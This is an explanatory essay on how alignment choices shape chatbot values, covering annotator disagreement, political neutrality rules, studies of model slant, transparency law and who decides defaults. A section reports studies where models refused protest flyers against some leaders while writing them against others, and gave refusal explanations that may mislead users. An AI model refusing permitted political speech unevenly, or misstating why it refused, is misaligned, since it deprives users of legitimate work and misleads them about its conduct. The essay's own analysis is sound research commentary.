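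Caution makes most sense when a mistake would be permanent, but avoiding a permanent mistake sometimes requires action. If a pollution level of 40 would wipe out a fish that lives nowhere else, leaving the filter off is the irreversible mistake. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone doesn't justify keeping things as they are, because a change can also turn out better than expected. Uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

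Krakovna and colleagues' preferred measure of distance, relative reachability, is meant to quantify irreversibility. It averages how much harder an action makes it to reach each possible state of the world. In the simplest version, a state is either reachable or not. Suppose a room contains a hundred intact vases, and a state is any combination of broken and unbroken ones. Breaking one vase makes half of all the states unreachable, and breaking every vase makes nearly all of them unreachable, so the penalty for destroying the whole collection is only about twice the penalty for breaking a single vase. This odd result arises partly because the measure counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues accept that we value some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback, though a developer would then have to decide whom to ask.

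## What a model does when people disagree

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close the high street to cars and 40% don't. A resident asks a chatbot whether the town should do it. Collecting more feedback won't end the disagreement, so the developer needs a default for questions like this.

| Default | What the resident reads | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Give the majority's answer | Close it | The larger camp among the annotators |
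| Take the midpoint | Close it at weekends | Moderates, and whichever camp makes the more extreme demand |
| Present several sides | The case for closing it and the case against | Every position that makes the list, including weak ones |
| Decline | The chatbot doesn't give opinions on this | People who like the street as it is |
| Adapt to the user | Whatever the resident already seems to think | People with settled views |

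Standard RLHF tends to produce the majority's answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* points out that the midpoint between opposing views is a political position too, although it sounds more impartial. The midpoint also moves when the extremes move. If campaigners start demanding a ban on cars in the whole town, closing the high street to cars all week becomes the compromise.

Presenting several sides gives the resident the most to think about. The paper calls this reasonable pluralism, after John Rawls, who left the word "reasonable" vague, so somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. The answers also get long, and a poor argument can look as good as the strong one beside it.

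Declining to answer treats both sides alike, and users understand it immediately. But it doesn't help the resident, and cars keep using the street in the meantime. A model can also avoid a question by offering a related fact, but this can imply an opinion. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies only that the present share is 30%, it may seem to endorse 30%.

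A model that adapts to its users repeats each person's opinion back to them. That is even-handed in a way, but users will rarely meet an argument they hadn't already accepted. This matters because chatbots can change people's opinions. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from ChatGPT, sometimes with a liberal or conservative bias added. Members of both parties tended to lean towards the bias of the version they used.

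*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* lists eight ways to approximate neutrality, including labelling a biased answer as biased and encouraging a market of models with different leanings. The researchers rate each one for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose, and none does well on all five.

A developer also has to decide which questions to treat as contested. The same researchers tested models that are now old on questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted plain answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several sides on 69% of the questions. Many people would call that a mistake, but somebody had to decide that those rights were settled, and the researchers describe their own choices about how models should respond to each kind of question as subjective.

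### Why annotators disagree

Most disagreements in preference data are less dramatic than these. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the five-country survey, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Even after it excluded disagreements where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one.

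| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request that both answers read sensibly | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and people differed over which they wanted. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs. But they show that treating disagreement as error is usually wrong. They also suggest that adapting to the user is often harmless, as when one person gets a short answer about necklaces and another gets a long one.

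Zhang and colleagues then checked whether reward models could detect disagreement among annotators. They trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority label for each MultiPref pair and another on every annotator's judgment. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every judgment |
|---|---|---|
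| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 82% | 69% |

Majority labels erase the split before training begins, so the first model was predictably as confident on divisive pairs as on the others. The second model apparently couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people, even though its training data included the dissenting votes and the Bradley–Terry formula can express a 60–40 split as a score gap of 0.4. It did slightly better on HelpSteer2, with 68% confidence on split pairs and 72% on agreed ones.

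Zhang and colleagues also trained their own version of the distributional reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, which give each answer a range of scores. Their model would pick out a badly split MultiPref pair from one other pair about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 46% for the standard model trained on majority labels. A developer could use such a model to flag some divisive questions for human review, but it would miss many.

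Tests can push developers towards picking a side as well. Many developers have one language model judge another's answers, and the judge in this study named a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed about, about as often as on the pairs they agreed about. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a test built from real requests. In 21 cases some answers complied and others refused, and the judge always chose an answer that complied. In another six, one model asked the user what they meant, and that model lost in five of them. The judges were 2024 models and newer ones may be better, but a developer whose model asks for clarification will lose marks on any test that rewards only direct answers.

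### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, has proposed a default for controversial questions, one that people can test by survey. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he first considers a simpler idea, that an AI model shouldn't change anyone's political views. In one experiment, talking politics with chatbots moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. A developer could train that effect away, but the resulting model would have an incentive to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. The robot that took sushi off a conveyor belt to keep the world as it was had the same fault.

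Stray proposes maximum equal approval. The model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. Survey respondents judge whether the text represents their view fairly among others, not whether it is the text they want. Someone who hopes to close the high street can therefore approve an answer that also explains the shopkeepers' worries. Stray took the idea partly from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute accept as fair descriptions of their views.

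Suppose the town surveys its residents about two possible answers:

| Answer | Approval among supporters of closing | Approval among opponents | Approval among all residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Y | 60% | 58% | 59% |

X has the higher average approval, and would even if the two camps were the same size (65% to 59%). Stray's rule leans towards Y, because the two camps approve of it almost equally. Choosing Y over X lowers approval among the supporters by 30 points and raises it in the smaller camp by 18. Whether that trade is fair depends on the goal. A town that wants to please as many readers as possible should use X, but a chatbot that both camps have to rely on for information has a better reason to use Y.

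Stray also describes the aim as "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously", which makes more sense than requiring equal percentages. Suppose a third answer, Z, has the approval of exactly 45% of each side. If the percentages had to match, Z would beat Y, although more people on each side approve of Y. By Stray's description, we compare the answers by their approval on the less satisfied side, which is 58% for Y, 45% for Z and 40% for X, so Y wins. This is the rule that protects the worst-off group, applied to approval. Shirali and colleagues objected to such rules because comparisons don't reveal how well off each group is in absolute terms. An approval survey avoids this objection because it asks each person for a yes or a no.

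Approval has to mean roughly the same thing on both sides, though. Stray mentions the hostile media effect, in which partisans see even careful, balanced reports as biased against them. He had a small Meta model answer whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He expected an answer that set out arguments both ways to do best, but thought even the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side. If one camp takes offence more quickly than the other, the rule will move the answer towards that camp. A camp that understood the rule could also deliberately withhold approval until the answer suited it better.

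This approach protects accuracy only indirectly. Stray argues that if people value evidence, an answer that omits important facts will lose approval from the side that notices. If they don't, an answer can keep its approval despite a flattering error. He would usually have a model simply state that the earth is round. For a user who believes the earth is flat, he would have it also include the best flat-earth arguments, hoping the user will reject them on their merits, because he thinks people deserve equal respect even when their opinions are not equally good.

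### Who decides what the sides are

Before running the survey, someone has to divide people into sides. Stray suggests including positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks a survey could handle perhaps three to five. Software such as Pol.is, a platform for public consultation, can help find these positions by grouping people according to how they vote on each other's statements. But someone still has to choose the statements and the number of groups. Stray also warns that an adversary could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe view look popular.

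The division can change the winner. Say the town's opponents are half shopkeepers and half commuters, and the researchers count them separately:

| Answer | Supporters | Shopkeepers | Commuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Y | 60% | 86% | 30% |

The two opposing groups still average 40% for X and 58% for Y. But the lowest approval is now 40% for X and 30% for Y, so X wins, although no resident has changed their mind. The survey can't determine whether the town has two sides or three, so choosing the division is a value judgment. Giving each side the same standing whatever its size, which Stray defends as a protection for minorities, is also a value judgment. It means a side with 5% of the town can keep an answer from winning as effectively as a side with the other 95%.

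### How models answer political questions

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results of a Washington Post test of six models in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70%. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

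The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern among American readers. In its experiment, 10,007 people compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, with Gemini the most neutral and OpenAI's models the most slanted. The hostile media effect can't explain why Democrats saw a slant in their own favour. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, so the slant is partly a default that developers could easily change.

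Presenting both sides also has drawbacks. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder also notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A one-sided answer is sometimes the right one, so the percentages don't measure how far each model is from a good answer.

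A Swedish study from the same summer found a different result for OpenAI's model. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches and opinion pieces, on 107 proposals from before Sweden's September election. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the proposals, far more than any other model. The two studies may have tested different model versions. They also set different tasks, and a model can take a side when someone asks for its view but still write a balanced article on request.

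Even the study's neutral requests were not quite neutral. The researchers' example is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already leans towards yes. This may partly explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the texts as supporting, opposing or balanced, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels by hand. Such labels can be unreliable. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, although judging whether a text supports a stated proposal is probably easier.

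Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign that most models are near the middle of Swedish politics, and identifies Grok as the exception on migration, crime and gender.

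The method makes that conclusion easy to reach. Each party's position on a proposal is −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The six models' distances ran from 1.45 to 1.92, so none of them was close to any party. A score near 0 can also be the average of texts that take opposite sides. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46, but it wrote 11 texts purely in favour, 20 purely against and 25 balanced ones.

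### The middle of which country?

When researchers ran a similar test in the United States, every model leaned towards the Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Swedish politics is generally further left on matters such as tax and welfare. An answer that is moderate in Sweden could therefore count as partisan in the United States. For example, GPT-5.5's support for a single public health insurer counted as left-wing in the Post's test, while one of the Swedish proposals was to give dental care the same subsidy that healthcare already receives.

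The political middle of a country also moves over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. If a model's answers stay the same while voters' views change, it will look more partisan each year, but if its answers change with voters' views, its definition of moderate will depend on the latest election.

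A developer could use the middle of opinion in each user's country, but that fails when the dispute is between countries. Stray cites research in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Each user may have found the answer reasonable, but the two answers can't both be right. Stray thinks everyone should get the same answer, which leaves open what that answer should be.

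### Refusals that protect some leaders

Declining is fair to both sides only if a model declines as readily for one as for the other. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this with ten models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the others.

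| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but evenly. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping. In some refusals, it said it didn't write such material about any political leader. The Board warns that these explanations don't reliably show why a model refused and may mislead users.

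The Board couldn't determine the cause but suggests that models may have picked up a bias from their training data or their developers' safety rules. Fortune (2026) describes a separate study by American academics, who found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign control when developers train them on non-English text that governments have influenced.

Concern for the user's safety could also explain part of the gap. The Board sent its requests from Australia and objects that the models applied restrictive laws to people outside the countries that have them, but the flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably assume that somebody would hand out the flyer there and might go to prison for it. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. The danger is a good reason to warn the user, who may know the risks better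 than the model. But whatever the motive, refusing leaves leaders who jail their critics with less criticism than leaders who tolerate it.

For both groups of countries, by contrast, the models refused 41% of requests for opinions, though the rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash often declined, while Grok 4 Fast nearly always gave the yes or no that the Oversight Board had asked for. The Board thinks developers' choices probably explain most of the difference between models.

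### Rules for contested topics

Some developers publish these choices. Anthropic says it works to "train Claude to be politically even-handed", and the Board found that the company's models tended to offer facts or several perspectives instead of an opinion. xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control. In 2025, OpenAI used its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, to tell its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe significant views fairly, and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

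OpenAI's rule of proportional attention differs from Stray's. If the evidence about the high street were evenly balanced, OpenAI's rule would give supporters of closing it about 60% of the space, whereas Stray would ask whether each side thought the answer fair, regardless of how many people each side had. Applying OpenAI's rule also requires deciding whose acceptance counts, since a view can be common in the town and rare in the country. If the rule still applied to GPT-5.5, the Post's results suggest that the model often failed to follow it.

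In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Because this rule depends on intention, a developer that hired whichever annotators were available and ended up with a partisan model would not obviously have broken it, though users would get the same answers as if the developer had made the model partisan on purpose.

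The political scientist Andrew Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, objected that the administration had not yet said what counts as ideological bias, how to measure it, or how to keep the policy from becoming state censorship. The White House budget office then issued guidance in December 2025 that has agencies ask sellers for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. An agency that wants to check the models' answers still has to choose a test. OpenAI's model would rank as the most partisan of the six on the Post's questions but the most balanced on the Swedish writing tasks.

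## Recording the choices and testing how much they matter

A federal agency that asks a seller for its model card may learn little about whose judgments trained the model. Outsiders can assess a developer's defaults only if the developer has written them down and measured their effects.

### What developers disclose

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents on six families of models for answers to the same ten questions. The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For six of the questions, Chalkidis found no answer for at least one family.

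| Question | Families with no answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the goals of training? | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| Which goal takes priority in a conflict? | Gemma, Qwen |
| How did the company hire and prepare annotators? | Gemma, Qwen |
| How did it choose the prompts? | Gemma |
| Did it filter the judgments? | Gemini, Gemma, Qwen |
| How many judgments did it collect? | Gemini, Gemma, Qwen |

In total, 14 of the 60 answers are blank, including 6 of the 18 on annotators, prompts and filtering. The count makes the companies look more open than they are, because an answer is blank only if none of a model family's documents touches on the question. For GPT and Claude, most of the detail comes from the two 2022 papers. Some answers also contain very little detail. For example, Google wrote that it chose prompts for Gemini 1.5 by "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases". Chalkidis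 left out the French company Mistral because its documents barely discuss the subject, and this omission also makes the industry look more open than it is. In Google's defense, it may have thought its Gemini papers covered Gemma too.

The newer documents in the survey generally contain less than the older ones. Anthropic's document for Claude 4 mentions that outside platforms manage the workers who pick preferred answers, and OpenAI's document for GPT-5 refers to the company's own safety policies. Chalkidis thinks this is partly because of secrecy, but also because companies now write mostly about reasoning and other new abilities, and because AI models supply more of the feedback.

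Later outside checks don't suggest much improvement. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, rated OpenAI's account of how it acquires data as unclear. In 2026, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that tracks developers' practices, found that developers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions information from "human trainers and researchers" as one of the company's sources.

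### What a useful record contains

Answers to Chalkidis's ten questions would make a decent record. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, liken collecting preference data to running a survey. They want developers to name the population they aim to represent, set quotas for groups within it, recruit through several channels and record annotators' backgrounds.

People can correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators only if these backgrounds are recorded. Suppose 80% of annotators are under 35, compared with half of adults in the population. If 60% of the younger annotators and 30% of the older ones prefer an answer, it has 54% support in the raw data. Weighting each age group by its share of the population lowers that to 45%, so the answer no longer has a majority.

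Xu and colleagues also ask developers to release each annotator's labels instead of an average. Their example is HelpSteer2, a public dataset that first gave only the mean of several people's scores and later added the individual scores. If five people all rate one answer 3 and rate another 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, both answers have a mean of 3, even though people disagree about the second. Individual labels let researchers study why people disagree and train distributional reward models on the disagreement.

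Many datasets have only one judgment per comparison, so there is no average to break down into individual judgments. The developer can still label each judgment with a code for its annotator, to see how much of the data each person supplied and whether anyone's choices follow a pattern.

A developer who must settle on a single answer can still record the views that lost. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. Later judges can read those dissents and are sometimes persuaded by them.

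### Finding the values in a dataset

Even with a perfect record of who the annotators were, a developer wouldn't know which qualities in an answer their choices reward. Nobody can read a hundred thousand pairs of answers to find out, so researchers have tried to automate the analysis.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to turn a dataset into a short list of rules:

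1. The model reads each pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. The model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, to see which choices the rule gets right.
5. The researchers drop rules that rarely apply or don't help, and keep the best of the rest.

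They test the list of rules by giving it to a model and counting how many of the original choices the model reproduces. In the hardest test, they reversed every label in a set of human judgments so that the model couldn't succeed by following its own preferences. With rules drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 66% of the labels on new comparisons, against 27% without the rules. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same rules, so the method depends on which model uses them.

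The rules can reveal differences between datasets. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule favouring answers that prioritise neutrality over information. Where the rule applied, such answers won 58% of comparisons in the PRISM dataset but 41% in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on anonymous models' answers.

But the researchers can't tell whether annotators followed these rules, and they point out that different lists of rules may explain the same data equally well, so someone could choose the list that makes a demographic group look bad. Their own comparison of two groups used only 30 and 80 pairs of answers, with none held back for testing.

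Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers instead of the choices. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model looks at examples and gives each feature a name, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

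$$P(\text{A chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\ell)}}$$

Here $z$ measures how much more of the feature A has than B, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. $\beta$ measures how strongly people favour the feature when the answers are equally long, $\gamma$ measures how strongly they favour length when the answers have the same amount of the feature, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. That is impressive for four features per pair, though it leaves a third of the reward model's improvement unexplained. In one dataset, some annotators had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. About 60% of these reasons matched at least one of the pair's features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those that didn't apply. The researchers had removed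 questions with objectively correct answers, so the results concern taste and values.

The datasets often reflect opposite preferences. In Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two, as many do with public datasets, trains on conflicting preferences and may never notice.

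One result shows why a developer should read examples as well as numbers. In Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, answers that stressed sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

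The method can also save money, because a developer can check whether the answers differ in ways that matter, such as religious outlook, before paying anyone to choose between them.

### A sensitivity test

Movva and colleagues went on to change the data and measure the result. They took up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request, reversed the labels and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely moved. When they recalculated LMArena's ranking of 30 models with reversed votes, 16 models moved by at least 50 points. (A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.)

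So an ordinary default like keeping the public's votes can determine whether a reward model favours safe answers. Reversing the votes is also a value judgment. Few people would defend votes for answers that help with crimes, but some of the harmful requests were sexual, and adults can reasonably disagree about those.

A developer could test every default in the same spirit:

1. List the defaults, and beside each one the alternative that a critic would be most likely to propose.
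2. Choose a set of test prompts with two answers each, before seeing any results.
3. Retrain the reward model with nothing changed except the random starting point, and count how many verdicts flip, meaning that the other answer now scores higher.
4. Change one default, retrain or rescore, and count again.
5. Publish both counts, with the reason for the option kept.

People are most likely to skip the control in step 3, and without it the count in step 4 is hard to interpret. The study that reported 18.6% of verdicts flipping when it filtered out inconsistent annotators had no such control. When the change being tested is a change of annotators, the right control is a second group from the same supplier.

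Some defaults take much more work to test than others. A developer can count old judgments for less, or weight annotators differently, just by retraining the reward model on data it already has. Testing a new annotator pool or a new set of answers means paying for more judgments, although a few thousand may be enough to show whether the default matters. Changing the reference model is the most expensive because the developer has to train the language model again.

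Here is one completed entry. It is an illustration: the pipeline, for a chatbot that helps students, is imaginary, and so are the numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Default | Every judgment counts once |
| Effect on influence | 20 of the 120 annotators made 70% of the judgments, so they have 70% of the weight |
| Alternative | Every annotator has the same total weight |
| Test set | 2,000 pairs of answers: 1,600 about facts, 400 giving advice |
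| Flips from retraining alone | 60 (3%) |
| Flips under the alternative | 214 (11%): 96 about facts (6%), 118 giving advice (30%) |
| Option kept | Every judgment counts once |
| Reason | The 20 busiest annotators did best on factual checks |
| Decided by | Head of training data, for review in six months |

The reason is a good one for factual questions, but it doesn't explain why those 20 people should have most of the say on whether a student ought to apologise to a professor. Most of the flips are on advice questions like this one. Readers can notice the problem because the count and the reason appear together. The developer could keep the rule for factual questions and give annotators equal weight on advice.

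The number of flips doesn't show which option is better, and even a few can matter. Ten flips on questions about suicide may be worse than 200 on questions about bullet points. Flips can also affect mostly one group of users. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse a group does than it would with a model trained for that group. Because the penalty for diverging from the reference model can prevent a new verdict from changing what users read, the developer should also check some of the final model's answers.

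Changing one default at a time also misses the effects of combinations. Suppose an answer wins with 54%, and either a new pool or a new weighting would take 3 points off. Each change alone leaves it winning with 51%, but together they bring it down to 48%. If a developer has seven defaults with two options each, testing every combination takes 128 versions of the pipeline, while testing single changes takes eight. A sensible compromise is to test combinations of only those changes that came close to flipping many verdicts on their own.

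### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content when they put a new model on the EU market. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment, so it includes preference data.

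The requirement is light, though. Judgments that a developer commissions from people come under "other sources of data", where the developer ticks yes or no and writes a description. The form has no line for how many annotators there were, how the developer chose them, what it told them or how often they disagreed. Another box covers the regional or demographic make-up of the training data as a whole, but only where that information is relevant and easy to provide. By contrast, a large company that collects text from the web must list the top 10% of the domains it used, by amount of content taken. The difference makes sense because one of the law's main aims is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The Commission also says that, to protect trade secrets, it doesn't require developers to disclose exactly how they curate data.

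Regulators can see more. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to fill in its *Model Documentation Form*, which covers the methods and resources they used to annotate data, what they designed the model to optimise for, and how and why they made the key design choices. This is close to the record a critic would want, but the recommended length for explaining the design choices is only 200 words. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can get these items only through a formal request, and must keep trade secrets confidential. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?*, the Open Data Institute welcomed the lines on annotation and asked for more about the labour involved.

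Developers were slow to comply even with the public part. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office could not fine developers until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated four days before those powers took effect, and the company's summary for GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

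The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, outside researchers grade the published summaries from A+ to F and list the missing ones. But a developer could earn a good grade for its summary without telling the public who its annotators were, because the form has no question about them.

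### Objections

All this costs money, as Xu and colleagues admit. But recording a choice or releasing individual labels that the developer already holds costs almost nothing. Retraining is the expensive part, and a developer can spend less on it by using a small reward model, as Movva and colleagues did, and by first testing the defaults that critics complain about most. A university team with one dataset can't be expected to do as much as a company with a billion users.

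Annotators' privacy is a harder problem. Of the 28 workers in Anthropic's 2022 table, one was Black. If the company had published each person's ethnicity beside their judgments, anyone who knew the team could have looked up that worker's opinions on abortion or immigration. Replacing names with codes doesn't help much when other details identify someone. A developer can use broad categories and merge groups with fewer than, say, ten members, but then the record omits the smallest minorities, who are often the people it should help to protect. It seems better to ask annotators for consent before they start, publish totals, and let researchers see the individual labels under a confidentiality agreement.

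Companies also regard their data and methods as trade secrets. This is a fair reason to withhold the data itself, or the exact instructions for catching dangerous requests, which people could use to evade detection. It is a much weaker reason to withhold how many annotators there were, how the company chose them or how many verdicts flipped. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their recruitment rules in 2022, and doing so doesn't seem to have hurt either company. For the details in between, the EU's approach of giving regulators confidential access is reasonable, provided that regulators use it.

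The most serious objection is that a documented choice can still be bad. The head of training data in the imaginary entry filled in every line but kept a rule that the evidence didn't support. A developer can also make a default look harmless by testing it against an alternative that hardly differs, or by choosing test prompts on which everyone agrees. Outsiders could prevent some of this by proposing their own alternatives and prompts. A published record can also make things worse if people take a completed form as proof that somebody has dealt with the problem.

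Still, a bad choice is easier to challenge when it has been recorded. A critic of the student chatbot could point to the 118 flipped verdicts and ask for a better reason for the choice. Without a record, the critic could only suspect that the annotators were the wrong people. The developer can ignore the critic either way. A record would also help under rules that depend on what a developer intended, such as the US order on neutrality, because it shows which alternatives the developer knew about.

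## Who should make the choices

After a developer has recorded and tested its defaults, someone still has to decide which options to keep. In the imaginary entry for the student chatbot, the head of training data made that decision alone. The customers who deploy the model, the general public or everyone a particular system affects could decide instead.

### Leaving it to the developer

Developers make most of these choices today, and some publish them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and behaviour. They thank outside reviewers, but the intentions are Anthropic's.

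Coyne also leaves the developer in charge, but recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding for each one whether annotators are extending the developer's judgment, supplying evidence or exercising authority. The maker of the student chatbot might set the tone itself, hire chemists to check the chemistry, and let a representative panel decide how the chatbot handles abortion. Each question would have its own annotators, instructions and checks. Even "helpful" should be split up, because it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Coyne cites earlier experiments in which separate judgments of such qualities worked better than one overall judgment.

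Scoring each quality separately takes more computing power, and the developer still has to combine the scores. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for inoffensiveness, while B scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, B wins by 14 to 12. If accuracy counts double, A wins by 20 to 19. Coyne replies that an ordinary reward model also weighs these qualities against each other, but with weights that nobody chose. That is a good argument for separate scores, which at least leave a record of the weights used to combine them.

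Sorting the questions takes judgment too, and one of Coyne's examples is debatable. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The group could then vote to have the chatbot withhold a fact that anyone can look up. It seems better to split this question as well, using election records to establish who won and letting the group decide only how much the chatbot should say about the dispute.

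### Leaving it to whoever deploys the system

A developer with many customers could let each of them decide whose judgments count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a tool that does this for flagging toxic comments. The customer describes a jury of 12, say six women and six men, half of them conservative, and the tool predicts how such a jury would rate a comment.

The tool uses each annotator's past ratings to predict how that person would rate a new comment, so no juror actually reads it. It draws 100 juries of 12 that fit the customer's description, averages the predicted ratings in each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and in the researchers' tests an average of 1 or more counted as toxic.

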